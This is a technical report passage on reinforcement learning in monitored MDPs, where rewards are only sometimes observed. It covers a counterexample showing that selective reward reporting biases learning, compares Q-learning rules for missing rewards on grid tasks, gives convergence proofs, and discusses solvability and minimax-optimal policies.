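None of the three properties restricts which of an action's possible rewards the monitor shows, so the proposition is false as stated when rewards are random. The following counterexample is original to this report and uses only the definitions above.

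The robot can put clean plates away a few at a time or in one tall stack. Carrying a few at a time always earns 0.5. Carrying the stack earns 2 if it arrives and −3 if it falls, with equal probability, so it earns −0.5 on average. The robot's sensors do not register broken plates, so the next state is the same whether or not the stack falls. The owner is always home and reports every reward of zero or more exactly, but says nothing when the reward is negative.

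All three properties hold. The process is ergodic because it has only one joint state. The robot always sees the reward for carrying a few plates and sees the reward for the stack about half the time, so the monitor function is ergodic under all three wordings. Every number the owner reports is the exact reward, so the monitor is truthful. The definition of a monitor function allows this behaviour because the environment reward is one of the function's inputs.

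The robot's reward table contains 0.5 for a few plates and 2 for the stack, so it learns to carry the stack. With a discount factor of 0.9, it estimates that doing so forever is worth 20. The true value is −5, while carrying a few plates at a time would be worth 5. More experience does not correct the error, because every report the robot receives about the stack is 2.

An algorithm might instead avoid the stack because half of the reports about it are missing. That would be right for china plates but wrong if the plates were plastic and a fall earned −0.01, because the stack would then earn 0.995 on average and be the better choice. In both cases the robot receives a 2 half the time and ⊥ half the time, so no algorithm can settle on the right policy for both.

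Telling the robot about the owner's habit would not solve the problem. The robot would then know that the hidden rewards are negative, but it would also need to know whether they are above or below −1, the value at which both ways of carrying the plates earn the same, and no report contains this information.

In a third case that produces the same reports, the stack never falls and always earns 2, but a camera has replaced the owner and fails at random to report on half of the stack trips. The reward table is then right. The table below compares the three cases.

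| | China plates | Plastic plates | Faulty camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the stack | 2 or −3 | 2 or −0.01 | always 2 |
| Missing reports | the negative rewards | the negative rewards | a random half |
| Average of the shown rewards | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| True average | −0.5 | 0.995 | 2 |
| Better choice | a few at a time | the stack | the stack |

Parisi and colleagues call a monitored MDP unsolvable if the agent cannot distinguish it from another monitored MDP and no policy is optimal in both. By their definition, the house with china plates is unsolvable, even though it has all the properties that their proposition requires.

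The bias comes from the monitor, not from when the agent asks for a report. The agent chooses its monitor action before the environment generates the reward, so it cannot ask only about trips that go well. It can ask more often in some rooms than others, but the table has separate entries for different environment states, so this does not distort any of the averages.

### The missing condition

The proof goes wrong where it assumes that the average of the observed rewards converges to the expected environment reward. What the average converges to is the expected value of the rewards that the monitor shows. For the two to be equal, the monitored MDP must satisfy

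E[ r̂^e | r̂^e ≠ ⊥, s, a ] = R^e(s^e, a^e)

for every joint state and joint action that can produce a visible reward, where R^e is the expected environment reward. In words, the rewards that the monitor shows must have the same average as all the rewards. For the china plates, the left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is −0.5.

Either of two simple requirements guarantees this. The first is that the probability of ⊥ depends only on the monitor's state and action, not on the size of the reward. The second is that rewards are deterministic, so each environment action gives the same reward in the same environment state and the monitor can't hide some reward values more often than others. Under either requirement, the average in the reward table converges to the right number and the proof works.

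The equation does not rule out every monitor that selects which rewards to show by their value. For example, if an action gives a reward of −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the monitor shows only the zeros, the average is still correct.

Parisi and colleagues do not state this condition in their main text or in their appendix on solvability. Their experiments satisfy it because none of their monitors depends on the size of the reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also omit the condition when they restate the assumptions behind the guarantee.

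Kazemipour and colleagues include the equation only in an appendix, as part of their definition of when an agent cannot tell two monitored MDPs apart. They define a truthful monitor without it in the main text, but their proof of how fast an agent learns depends on it, because they treat the observed rewards as independent samples whose mean is the true reward. The equation that fixes the proposition was therefore in print by 2025, though they did not present it as a correction.

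One of the monitors that Kazemipour and colleagues use as a benchmark does select which rewards to show based on their value. It always shows a reward of zero and hides any other reward half the time. This is harmless in a grid where stepping onto a snake always gives −10, but it could mislead the agent when rewards are random. An action that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability is worth 0.5 on average, but this monitor would show all the zeros and only half the ones. The shown rewards would average 1/3, so the agent would wrongly prefer an action that always gives 0.4.

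Statisticians have studied the same problem in surveys and medical trials, using a classification from Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. Data are "missing at random" if the probability that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. They are "missing not at random" if it also depends on the missing value itself, as when people with high incomes are less willing to reveal their income. The average reported income is then too low, however many people take part.

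An owner who reports every reward when home and none when away produces rewards that are missing at random, because the robot can see whether the owner is home. The owner who keeps quiet about broken plates produces rewards that are missing not at random. An analyst generally cannot tell from the observed values which of the two applies, just as the robot cannot distinguish the silent owner from the faulty camera. Both the analyst and the robot's designer need outside knowledge of why values are missing.

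### Human supervisors and sensors

Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions, particularly monitor ergodicity and truthfulness, may not hold in real problems. An ergodic process is hard to find outside a simulator because robots break things that nobody repairs, and a supervisor who loses patience may never come back.

Even where nothing is irreversible, there may be too many states to visit. The theorem requires infinitely many visits to each state. Mohammedalamen and Bowling simulate a robot that waters eight plants on a grid of 100 cells, and a table for this small task would need more than 10¹⁸ states. An agent that visited a million of them per second would take more than 30,000 years to see each state once.

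Kazemipour and colleagues call monitor ergodicity "a very stringent condition". They point out that instruments may cover only part of the space where an agent works, that supervisors may never be available in the evening, and that training may not cover every state the agent meets after deployment. Mohammedalamen and Bowling similarly argue that people do not have time to give constant feedback and that a moisture sensor for every plant may cost too much.

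The property requires only that each reward be visible in some monitor state, so feedback need not be constant. A single portable sensor that someone moves from pot to pot would satisfy it. A supervisor who never works in the evening would too, provided that each action earns the same reward by day and by night. The property fails if those rewards differ, or if nobody can ever inspect the result, as with cleaning the inside of a sealed duct.

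Strict truthfulness is probably rarer than either kind of ergodicity, since even a kitchen scale off by one gram violates it. So does a person who rates a chore from one to five stars, because the rating rounds the reward and clips it at both ends. Most instruments also have some random error, which violates the definition even when it averages out to zero and does not bias a reward table.

Equipment can also fail without producing a ⊥. Kazemipour and colleagues include silent data corruption, in which a computer produces a wrong result without any sign of an error, among the hardware failures they cite as reasons for missing rewards. The agent then receives a number that looks like any other, so the failure violates truthfulness.

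The condition on selective reporting is easy to violate even when every report is exact. Some people report only what pleases them or only what displeases them. If the owner in the plate example reported only negative rewards, the stack would appear to earn −3, and the robot would avoid it even if it fell only once in a thousand trips. Sensors can also fail more often at some values than at others. A leak detector that works in a small puddle may short-circuit in a flood, so a robot that learns from the average of its records will underestimate the damage a leak can do.

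## How Q-learning converges when rewards are missing

Q-learning needs a reward at every step to compute its target. When the monitor returns ⊥, the agent has no reward to use, so its designer must choose a rule for that case. Parisi and colleagues compared five rules on small grids. Four of them can settle on a bad policy even when the monitor is truthful and the agent can see every reward in some monitor state. The fifth is the reward table that the proof of their proposition relies on.

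### The three grids

All three tasks use the nine-cell grid and the 50-step limit described earlier. The agent starts in the top-left cell and moves left, right, up or down; if it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99.

In the Simple grid, all other moves give a reward of 0. At each step the agent can ask for monitoring, which incurs a penalty of 0.2 and shows the exact reward. Otherwise it sees ⊥ instead of the reward. The Penalty grid has the same monitor but adds cells that give −10. In both grids, the best policy is to go to the goal without asking for monitoring, avoiding any penalty cells.

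The Button grid keeps the penalty cells but has no action for asking. Instead, the agent turns the monitor on or off by moving down in the bottom-right cell, which presses a button on the cell's bottom wall. While the monitor is on, the agent sees every reward and loses 0.2 per step. The monitor starts each episode on or off at random. The best policy is to take a safe route to the goal and, if the monitor is on, turn it off along the way.

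The table shows what each rule learned within 10,000 steps. The result was the same in all 100 runs, each with different random numbers.

| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it as 0 | asks only on the move to the goal | crosses penalty cells unmonitored | crosses penalty cells and turns the monitor on |
| Skip the update | always asks | always asks | leaves the monitor on; moves at random when it is off |
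| Two Q-functions, joint choice | optimal | optimal | gets stuck at the start when the monitor is on |
| Two Q-functions, sequential choice | optimal | optimal | never turns the monitor off |
| Reward table | optimal | optimal | optimal |

Suppose the direct route to the goal takes two moves and crosses a penalty cell, while the safe route takes six moves and reaches the button's cell after four. The best return in the Penalty grid is then 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, because the reward of 1 arrives on the sixth move.

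### Replacing ⊥ with a fixed number

As in the chain of three states, an agent that treats ⊥ as 0 can avoid seeing a penalty by not asking for the reward. In the Penalty grid, it takes the direct route and asks only on the last move, where the visible reward of 1 exceeds the 0.2 deducted for asking. It estimates a return of 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, but its true return is about −9.2. In the Button grid, it turns the monitor on because the reward of 1 that becomes visible at the goal exceeds the amount deducted for a few monitored steps.

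Parisi and colleagues also tried replacing missing rewards with −10 and with 1. With −10, which is as bad as the worst reward in the grids, the agent always seeks monitoring, as it did with −20 in the chain. With 1, the agent never asks for monitoring and never goes to the goal. It counts each unmonitored move as earning 1, so it values wandering forever at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while reaching the goal ends the episode. In the Button grid, this agent avoids the penalty cells until it has turned the monitor off, and then wanders across them.

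No other constant c works in the Simple grid either. If c is below 0.8, the agent asks on the move into the goal when it should not, because asking brings 0.8 and not asking appears to bring only c. If c is 0.8 or more, the agent never finishes, because wandering unmonitored appears to be worth 100c and entering the goal only c.

### Skipping the update

If the agent leaves its estimates unchanged whenever the reward is missing, it never updates its estimates for moving without asking in the Simple and Penalty grids. These estimates started at −10 in the main experiments, while the estimates for monitored moves rose as the agent found the goal, so the agent learned to ask at every step. On the six-move safe route, asking at every step subtracts about 1.17 from the return, which is more than reaching the goal adds. The return is about −0.22, so the agent would do better to stand still and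 never ask.

In the Button grid, the agent learns nothing while the monitor is off. All its estimates for that monitor state stay at the same starting value, so it moves at random.

The starting value can also reverse the agent's behaviour. When Parisi and colleagues started every estimate at 1, the agent never learned to ask and moved at random in all three grids. Estimates for monitored moves could not rise above 1, and no experience could lower the estimates for unmonitored moves.

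### Choosing both actions from two Q-functions

Skipping the update also wastes the monitor reward, which the agent always sees. The next two rules avoid this by keeping two Q-functions. The first, Q^e, covers environment rewards and depends only on the environment's state and action. The agent updates it only when it sees a reward:

Q^e(s^e, a^e) ← (1 − α) Q^e(s^e, a^e) + α [ r̂^e + γ max_b Q^e(s^e′, b) ]

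The second, Q^m, covers monitor rewards and depends on the joint state and joint action, because the environment's state and action can affect the next monitor state. The agent updates Q^m at every step.

Under the joint rule, the agent picks the pair of environment and monitor actions with the largest sum Q^e + Q^m. This works in the Simple and Penalty grids because Q^m does not depend on the environment action. The agent can always avoid asking, so Q^m is 0 for any move without a request and −0.2 for any move with one. The largest sum therefore combines the best environment action with no request.

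In the Button grid, the two Q-functions conflict. If the agent is in the top-left cell and the monitor is on, it has these choices.

| First move | Q^e | Q^m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, onto a penalty cell | −9.01 | −0.40 | −9.41 |
| Down, along the safe route | 0.95 | −0.79 | 0.16 |
| Up or left, into a wall | 0.94 | −0.59 | 0.35 |

Q^m for moving right is only −0.40 because the direct route ends the episode, and therefore the monitoring penalty, after two steps. Moving down puts the agent one cell further from the goal by that route. Moving into a wall delays the agent by only one step, and Q^e barely falls because the safe route is still available afterwards. The agent therefore moves into the wall, which leaves it in the same state, so it repeats the move until the episode times out.

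Q^e is computed as if the agent will take the safe route later, and Q^m as if it will take the direct route. The agent cannot do both, so their sum is not the value of any policy.

Parisi and colleagues give a simpler example with an agent in the middle of three cells. Moving left gives an environment reward of 1, moving right gives a monitor reward of 1, and either move ends the episode. Staying gives no reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, staying has a Q^e of 0.99, because the agent could go left next, and a Q^m of 0.99, because it could go right next. The sum is 1.98, compared with 1 for either move, so the agent stays forever and earns no reward.

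### Choosing the environment action first

The sequential rule removes this conflict by giving priority to environment rewards. The agent first picks the environment action with the largest Q^e, then the monitor action with the largest Q^m given that choice. The target for Q^m also uses the next environment action with the largest Q^e, so Q^m estimates the monitor rewards that the agent will collect under this rule.

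In the Button grid, the agent now reaches the goal by the safe route but does not press the button on the way. Suppose it is in the button's cell, two moves from the goal, with the monitor on. If it goes straight to the goal, it earns 0.99 in environment reward and loses about 0.40 to monitoring, which leaves 0.59. If it presses the button first, it reaches the goal one step later and earns 0.98 with no further monitoring penalty. Pressing the button gives the higher total, but the agent does not press it because Q^e includes only the environment reward, which is 0.99 without the press and 0.98 with it.

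Parisi and colleagues call a solvable monitored MDP invariant if some policy maximizes both the total reward and the environment reward alone. The Simple and Penalty grids are invariant because the agent can take an optimal path to the goal without asking to see the reward. The Button grid is not invariant, because a policy that maximizes environment reward never uses a step to press the button.

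They prove that the sequential rule converges to an optimal policy in every invariant monitored MDP that meets the conditions of their main proposition. Environment rewards do not depend on the monitor, so Q^e converges to the optimal values of the environment alone. Once the environment actions are fixed, choosing the monitor actions is an ordinary MDP in which the agent sees every reward, and Q-learning solves it. Without invariance, this argument fails. The sequential rule always learns a policy that maximizes environment reward, and no such policy is optimal overall.

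The result needs an extra condition when two environment actions are equally good. Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen through the hall or the garden in the same number of steps, but walking through the hall turns on a camera, which gives a monitor reward of −0.2. The garden route maximizes both the environment reward and the total, so the monitored MDP is invariant. But Q^e gives the two routes the same value, and a robot that breaks ties arbitrarily may always choose the hall. The robot should break ties in favour of the larger Q^m. This may still fail when rewards are random, because the two estimates of Q^e will rarely be exactly equal.

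### The reward table

The remaining rule uses a single Q-function for the total reward and replaces each missing environment reward with an estimate. The agent stores two numbers for each pair of environment state and environment action: a count N(s^e, a^e) of the rewards it has seen and their running average R̂(s^e, a^e). If the monitor reports a number r̂^e, the agent first updates both:

N(s^e, a^e) ← N(s^e, a^e) + 1

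R̂(s^e, a^e) ← [ (N(s^e, a^e) − 1) R̂(s^e, a^e) + r̂^e ] / N(s^e, a^e)

If the report is ⊥, it leaves both unchanged. In either case it then updates the Q-function for the joint state s and joint action a:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ R̂(s^e, a^e) + r^m + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The target uses the table's average even when the agent has just seen the reward. Before the first report for a pair, the table contains an arbitrary starting value. The first report replaces it completely, since N − 1 is then 0.

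Suppose the agent in the Penalty grid once asks for monitoring as it crosses a penalty cell and sees −10. The table now contains −10 for that move. If the agent later makes the same move without asking, it receives ⊥, but the target still contains −10. The agent learns that the move is bad with or without monitoring, and that asking only makes it 0.2 worse.

In the Button grid, the agent can also learn that pressing the button is worth the step it takes. Its Q-function includes both kinds of reward, so the agent compares 0.98 with 0.59 instead of with 0.99.

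The table relies on the separation between environment and monitor and needs an entry for every pair of environment state and environment action. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replace the table with function approximation, which estimates rewards for unfamiliar pairs from familiar ones. The proof below applies only to the table.

### The proof: the agent keeps seeing every reward

The proof assumes a finite monitored MDP with bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, and the three properties of ergodicity and truthfulness. It also requires the rewards the monitor shows to have the same average as all the rewards, which rules out selective disclosure. The agent follows a GLIE exploration rule, and its step sizes satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions for every pair of joint state and joint action.

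For Q-learning to converge, the agent must try every joint action in every joint state infinitely often. Singh and colleagues prove this for ordinary MDPs in which every state is reachable from every other, and their argument also applies to the combined MDP.

Under ε-greedy exploration with ε = c/n(s), the probabilities of choosing any given action on successive visits to a state add up to infinity. From this, Singh and colleagues conclude that the agent takes the action infinitely often, using an extended version of the Borel-Cantelli lemma that conditions each probability on everything that happened before. The ordinary lemma requires the choices to be independent for this conclusion, but here each choice changes the estimates behind later ones.

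Now suppose the agent visits some states infinitely often and others only finitely often. Since every state is reachable, some action leads with positive probability from a state in the first group to a state in the second. The agent takes that action infinitely often, so with probability 1 it also enters that state in the second group infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

An ergodic monitor function then ensures, as explained earlier, that the agent sees every environment reward infinitely often.

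### The proof: the table converges to the mean rewards

Let x₁, x₂, x₃, … be the successive rewards that the agent sees for one environment state-action pair (s^e, a^e). Each has mean R^e(s^e, a^e), and the table contains their average. This average converges to the mean with probability 1 by the strong law of large numbers.

The proof requires that, with probability 1, the average eventually gets close to the mean and stays there. The law of large numbers guarantees this. Parisi and colleagues instead cite the central limit theorem, which describes the typical size and distribution of the remaining error. That error shrinks like 1/√n after n rewards, which implies only that the average is probably close to the mean at any particular late time.

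The basic law of large numbers also assumes independent samples, but the agent's past rewards can influence when it collects the next one. For example, it may avoid a cell for a long time after a bad result. This does not bias the average, because the next visible reward has mean R^e whatever happened before. A version of the law for martingales, which are sums whose next change has mean zero given the past, applies here if rewards are bounded.

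### The proof: the table's error disappears from the Q-update

The Q-update uses the table's average in place of the mean reward. The error in each target tends to zero, but this alone does not guarantee that the Q-values converge to the right limit, because small errors can add up.

A number that should stay constant can grow without limit even when the errors in its updates tend to zero and the step sizes satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. This happens if each step t from 2 onwards adds an error of 1/ln t multiplied by a step size of 1/t, because the sum of 1/(t ln t) is infinite.

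Parisi and colleagues argue that their update and ordinary Q-learning are "equivalent in the limit" and then apply the known convergence theorem. Justifying this requires showing that the errors cannot accumulate. Singh and colleagues supply a suitable lemma, which extends a theorem from *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993).

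The lemma concerns a finite set of errors Δ_t(x), which change according to

Δ_{t+1}(x) = (1 − α_t(x)) Δ_t(x) + α_t(x) F_t(x)

F_t(x) is the error of the new target. Write ‖Δ_t‖ for the largest absolute error at time t. The errors converge to zero with probability 1 if three conditions hold:

1. The step sizes α_t(x) lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions for every x.
2. Given the history up to time t, the expected value of F_t(x) is at most κ‖Δ_t‖ + c_t in absolute value for every x, where κ is a constant below 1 and c_t converges to zero with probability 1.
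3. Given the same history, the variance of F_t(x) is at most K(1 + ‖Δ_t‖)² for some constant K.

Singh and colleagues added the term c_t because they needed it for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. In their proof, c_t covers the effect of exploratory actions, while here it covers the error in the reward table.

To apply the lemma, let x be a pair of joint state s and joint action a, and let Δ_t(s, a) be Q_t(s, a) − Q∗(s, a). The target's error is

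F_t(s, a) = R̂(s^e, a^e) + r^m + γ max_b Q_t(s′, b) − Q∗(s, a)

The Bellman equation gives Q∗(s, a) as R^e(s^e, a^e) + R^m(s^m, a^m) plus the discounted value of the next state. The mean of r^m cancels R^m, so the expected value of F_t(s, a) is

E[ R̂(s^e, a^e) ] − R^e(s^e, a^e) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ max_b Q_t(s′, b) − max_b Q∗(s′, b) ]

where E is the expectation given the history. The last term is at most γ‖Δ_t‖ in absolute value, by the same contraction argument as in ordinary Q-learning. The difference between the first two terms is the expected error in the table, so κ is γ and c_t is the largest such error.

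If the agent has seen the current reward, the table entry in the target already includes it, but c_t still tends to zero. When no reward exceeds M in absolute value, adding one reward to an average of N rewards changes that average by at most 2M/(N + 1), which tends to zero because N grows without limit. The variance condition holds because rewards and table entries are bounded.

The lemma therefore applies, and Q_t(s, a) converges to Q∗(s, a) with probability 1 for every joint state and joint action. This holds even when the monitor always returns ⊥ for that state and action, as long as the same environment reward is visible in some other monitor state.

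The contraction prevents runaway growth like that in the earlier example. If γ is 0.9 and all errors in the Q-values are below D, then once c_t has fallen below 0.01D, every expected target is within 0.91D of the true value, compared with 0.9D in ordinary Q-learning. Repeating the argument with successively smaller bounds, as in ordinary Q-learning, shows that the errors still shrink to zero.

### The proof: the policy becomes optimal

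Because there are finitely many states and actions, some smallest gap g separates the value of the best action in a state from the value of any worse action there. Once every estimate is within g/2 of its true value, a greedy policy is optimal. In the limit, the agent's exploration rule becomes greedy, so its behaviour becomes optimal.

The proof does not bound how long convergence takes. Kazemipour and colleagues list having only asymptotic guarantees like this one among the limitations of earlier algorithms for monitored MDPs.

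### Results without noise

Parisi and colleagues measured how long the agent takes to converge in practice by comparing the reward-table rule with an oracle, a Q-learning agent that sees every environment reward but still takes monitor actions and receives monitor rewards. They gave the oracle a reward table too, to make the comparison fair.

The experiments also include three harder tasks. In N-Monitor, one of five monitors, chosen at random, is on at each step, and the agent must query one. If it queries the one that is on, it sees the reward and loses 0.2; otherwise it sees ⊥ and gains 0.001. Limited-Time uses the monitor that switches off at random and stays off until the next episode. Limited-Use uses the battery-powered monitor and gives an extra monitor reward of 1 for reaching the goal with the battery empty. The best policy is to turn the monitor on, wait for the battery to run down,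 and then go to the goal.

The table gives the average number of steps the agent took to settle on an optimal policy, up to a maximum of 10,000. Where some of the 100 runs failed, a percentage shows how many succeeded. The averages include only successful runs, so they understate the difficulty where some runs failed.

| Task | Oracle | Reward table | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 134 | 130 |
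| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 533 | 535 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | never | never |
| N-Monitor | 1,568 | 2,146 | 1,639 | never |
| Limited-Time | 1,911 | 2,109 (97%) | 2,728 (72%) | 2,755 (73%) |
| Limited-Use | 2,157 | 2,252 | never | 2,940 (99%) |

Neither treating a missing reward (⊥) as 0 nor skipping the update led to an optimal policy in any of the six tasks. Of the five rules, only the reward table succeeded in all six.

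The sequential rule failed completely in Button and Limited-Use, the two tasks that are not invariant. In Limited-Use, waiting for the battery delays the environment reward, so a policy that maximizes environment reward never waits. In N-Monitor, which is invariant, the sequential rule was faster than the reward table. One likely reason is that Q^e needs only 36 entries there (nine cells times four moves), while a Q-function for the joint state and joint action needs 900.

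The joint rule failed in N-Monitor because of the tiny rewards for asking the wrong monitor. An agent that collects 0.001 at every step forever gets a discounted total of 0.1. When the agent is next to the goal, moving into the goal has a Q^e of 1 and a Q^m of 0.001, which sum to 1.001. Moving into a wall has a Q^e of 0.99 and a Q^m of about 0.1, which sum to about 1.09, so the agent stays beside the goal.

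The reward table has another advantage in Limited-Time. Once the monitor is off, an agent with two Q-functions can't update Q^e for the rest of the episode, but an agent with a reward table keeps learning from rewards it has already seen. This helps explain why it succeeded in 97 per cent of runs, against 72 and 73 per cent for the others.

### Results with noisy rewards

Parisi and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every environment reward and allowed 100,000 steps. Only the oracle and the reward-table rule ever converged to an optimal policy.

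| Task | Oracle | Reward table | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6,703 | 10,790 | 1.6 |
| Penalty | 5,686 | 9,793 | 1.7 |
| Button | 5,640 | 11,312 | 2.0 |
| N-Monitor | 23,087 | 56,346 (97%) | 2.4 |
| Limited-Time | 26,977 | 58,790 (99%) | 2.2 |
| Limited-Use | 20,197 | 47,342 (97%) | 2.3 |

Even the oracle needed about 70 times as many steps in the Simple grid as it did without noise. One wasted move loses about 1 per cent of the goal's value, so the gap g between a good move and a slightly worse one is about 0.01. To tell the two apart, the agent's estimates have to be accurate to about 0.005, a tenth of the noise in a single reward. An average of 100 rewards has a typical error of 0.005, and the agent needs such averages for a few dozen pairs of cell and move, which alone requires several thousand visible rewards.

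The sequential and joint rules fail under noise largely because Parisi and colleagues used a constant step size of 1 in their experiments, so each update replaced the old estimate entirely. Every new value of Q^e therefore contained all the noise in the latest reward, and that noise was five times the gap between neighbouring choices. The reward table averages the noise before it enters the Q-update. With shrinking step sizes, the sequential rule would average it too, and its convergence theorem would apply in the invariant tasks.

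A constant step size of 1 also violates the second Robbins-Monro condition, so the experiments do not meet the assumptions of the proof. This step size did little harm with the reward table, because movement in the grid is deterministic and the monitors' random changes do not affect the value of the best policy. The exploration rate fell steadily to zero by the end of training, so exploration was not infinite either. The experiments show the algorithm's finite-time performance under simpler settings than the theorem requires.

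Q-learning takes longer than the oracle because it has to wait for visible rewards. In N-Monitor, an agent that asks at random picks the active monitor only one time in five, and it receives a reward of 0.001 for a wrong choice. Unlike later algorithms, random exploration does not deliberately direct the agent towards rewards it has not yet seen.

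## Rewards that are never shown

The convergence proof for the reward table requires the monitor to keep showing every environment reward. If the robot never sees the reward for mopping the attic, the table keeps its arbitrary starting value for that action forever, and the error carries over into the Q-values. Whether the error matters depends on what else the robot could do. Parisi and colleagues separate the harmless cases from the others by asking which monitored MDPs the agent cannot tell apart.

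### Problems that look the same

Take two monitored MDPs, m₁ and m₂, with the same joint states, joint actions, transition rule and monitor rewards. They are indistinguishable if every policy gives every finite record of observations the same probability in both:

P(τ | m₁, π) = P(τ | m₂, π) for every policy π and every record τ

A record τ lists the joint states, joint actions, proxy rewards and monitor rewards up to some step, but not the environment rewards. For example, if the monitor always reports ⊥ for the attic, a house where mopping the attic earns 1 is indistinguishable from one where it earns −5.

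If an agent cannot tell m₁ from m₂ and cannot tell m₂ from m₃, it cannot tell m₁ from m₃ either. Indistinguishability therefore divides monitored MDPs into separate classes, and {m} denotes the class that contains m.

Parisi and colleagues let the monitor function vary within a class, which makes the definition too broad. Suppose a monitor reports every reward exactly. Another monitored MDP could negate every reward and have a monitor that negates it again before reporting it. The agent would see the same numbers in both, so even an ordinary MDP would be indistinguishable from one in which its best policy is the worst.

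Kazemipour and colleagues avoid this by keeping the monitor function fixed and truthful, so the members of a class differ only in their environment rewards. They also require the shown rewards to have the correct average, which rules out selective reporting. The definitions below use their version.

### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless

A monitored MDP m is solvable if at least one policy is optimal in every member of its class. If Π∗(m′) is the set of optimal policies for m′, this means

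⋂ Π∗(m′) ≠ ∅, taken over all m′ in {m}

Otherwise m is unsolvable. If the robot could also do nothing and earn 0, the attic would make its problem unsolvable, because mopping would be right in one house and wrong in the other.

Parisi and colleagues also state a test that compares m with one other member of its class at a time. It classifies m as unsolvable exactly when some member shares no optimal policy with m. Any such member proves that m is unsolvable, but some unsolvable problems have none. Suppose the robot must leave a parcel with one of two neighbours, which ends the episode, and the monitor never shows the reward. If m is the case where both choices earn 0, every policy is optimal in m, so m shares an optimal policy with every member of its class. The class also contains a case where only choosing the left neighbour earns 1 and a case where only choosing the right neighbour does.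 No policy is optimal in both, so m is unsolvable by the definition, although the test classifies it as solvable.

Comparing every pair of members does not fix the test. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026), which studies agents that can accept a penalty to verify outcomes, gives an example with three possible worlds and three actions. In each world, a different action is worth 0 and the other two are worth 1. A robot would face this problem if it had three unlabelled bottles of floor cleaner and knew only that one ruins the floor. For any two of the worlds, some bottle is safe in both, but no bottle is safe in all three.

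Wang measures such conflicts by minimax regret. A policy's regret in a world is the best achievable value there minus the policy's own value. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve across all the worlds, and it is zero in a solvable problem. A robot that picks a bottle at random ruins the floor with probability 1/3, and no other policy does better in the worst case, so the minimax regret is 1/3.

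An unsolvable problem is hopeless if its class contains every possible assignment of environment rewards, as when the monitor always returns ⊥. The agent can then learn nothing about the environment rewards, although it can still learn the monitor rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe hopeless problems as those in which every policy is optimal for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out, but this is not quite right when monitor actions carry penalties. For example, if the owner never reports anything, a phone call still incurs a penalty of 0.2, so a policy that includes phone calls is not optimal for any environment rewards.

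Many unsolvable problems are not hopeless. Parisi and colleagues describe a grid with a visible reward of 1 at the goal and one cell whose reward the agent never sees. The agent cannot know whether to cross that cell, but it can know that going around it to the goal is better than wandering forever among cells that give 0.

### Why no algorithm can solve an unsolvable class

Suppose m is unsolvable. A finite monitored MDP has finitely many deterministic policies (policies that never choose at random), and each is suboptimal in some member of the class. Picking one such member for each policy gives a finite list m₁, …, m_k, and no deterministic policy is optimal in every member of the list. No randomized policy is either, because if one were, a deterministic policy that in each state always takes one of the actions the randomized policy might take there would also be optimal in every member.

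Suppose we run any learning algorithm in each of the k members. The algorithm chooses actions using only its past observations, and each joint state and action produces the same distribution of observations in every member. The policy it settles on therefore has the same distribution in every member. Since no policy is optimal in all of them, the probabilities of failure in the k members add up to at least 1, so the algorithm fails with probability at least 1/k in at least one member.

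If two members have no optimal policy in common, the algorithm fails at least half the time in one of them. Wang also bounds the size of the failure for a pair of worlds with opposite outcomes. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and if a course of events has outcome y in one world, it has outcome at most 1 − y in the other. A policy's values in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so its value is at most 1/2 in one of them. If the best policy in each world has value 0.9, then in at least one of the worlds, an agent that never verifies an outcome has at least an even chance of ending up with a policy whose value is at least 0.4 below the best.

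### Unseen rewards that change nothing

Suppose no reward can exceed 1, and the robot ends its day either in the charging dock or in the garage. It earns 1 for ending in the dock, which the monitor shows, and a reward for ending in the garage that the monitor never shows. Ending in the dock is optimal whatever the garage reward is, so the problem is solvable even though one reward is permanently hidden.

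Kazemipour and colleagues remark that a monitored MDP is unsolvable "if even one environment reward is *never* observable". The dock and the garage are a counterexample under the original definition of solvability, as long as rewards have a known upper limit. Without one, the garage might earn 2. The remark matches a stricter test in their appendix, which counts a problem as solvable only if its class has a single member. They justify this test by saying that a second member may have different optimal policies. However, it may also have the same ones.

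An unseen reward is also harmless if the agent can't avoid it. If every route out of the robot's cupboard starts with the same move, the reward for that move affects all policies equally.

To test for solvability in general, one can write a policy's value as a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent collects that reward. The difference between two policies' values is then linear in the unseen rewards, so it is smallest when each unseen reward is at its upper or lower limit. A policy that is optimal for every combination of these limits is therefore optimal for all values in between. With three unseen rewards, there are eight combinations to check.

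### Assuming the worst

When a problem is unsolvable, the agent needs some other objective. Parisi and colleagues suggest maximizing the expected return in the worst member of the class:

π_minimax ∈ argmax_π min_{m′ ∈ {m}} E[ Σ_t γᵗ (r_t^e + r_t^m) | π, m′ ]

Every policy does worst when all the unseen rewards are at their lower limit, r_min, because raising an unseen reward can never lower a policy's value. The worst member is therefore the same for every policy, and Kazemipour and colleagues define the minimax-optimal policy as the optimal policy of that single monitored MDP. Finding this policy is then an ordinary MDP problem, and they give an algorithm that learns it.

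They illustrate the objective with an agent that can go left, up or right. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The minimax-optimal policy is to go up, even if the treasure is there.

This policy is attractive because it guarantees a minimum average value. Suppose the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1, as in one of Kazemipour and colleagues' test grids. Going up earns 0.1 whatever is on the left, and no other policy guarantees as much. More generally, the minimax-optimal policy earns at least its worst-case value on average in every member of the class, including the real one.

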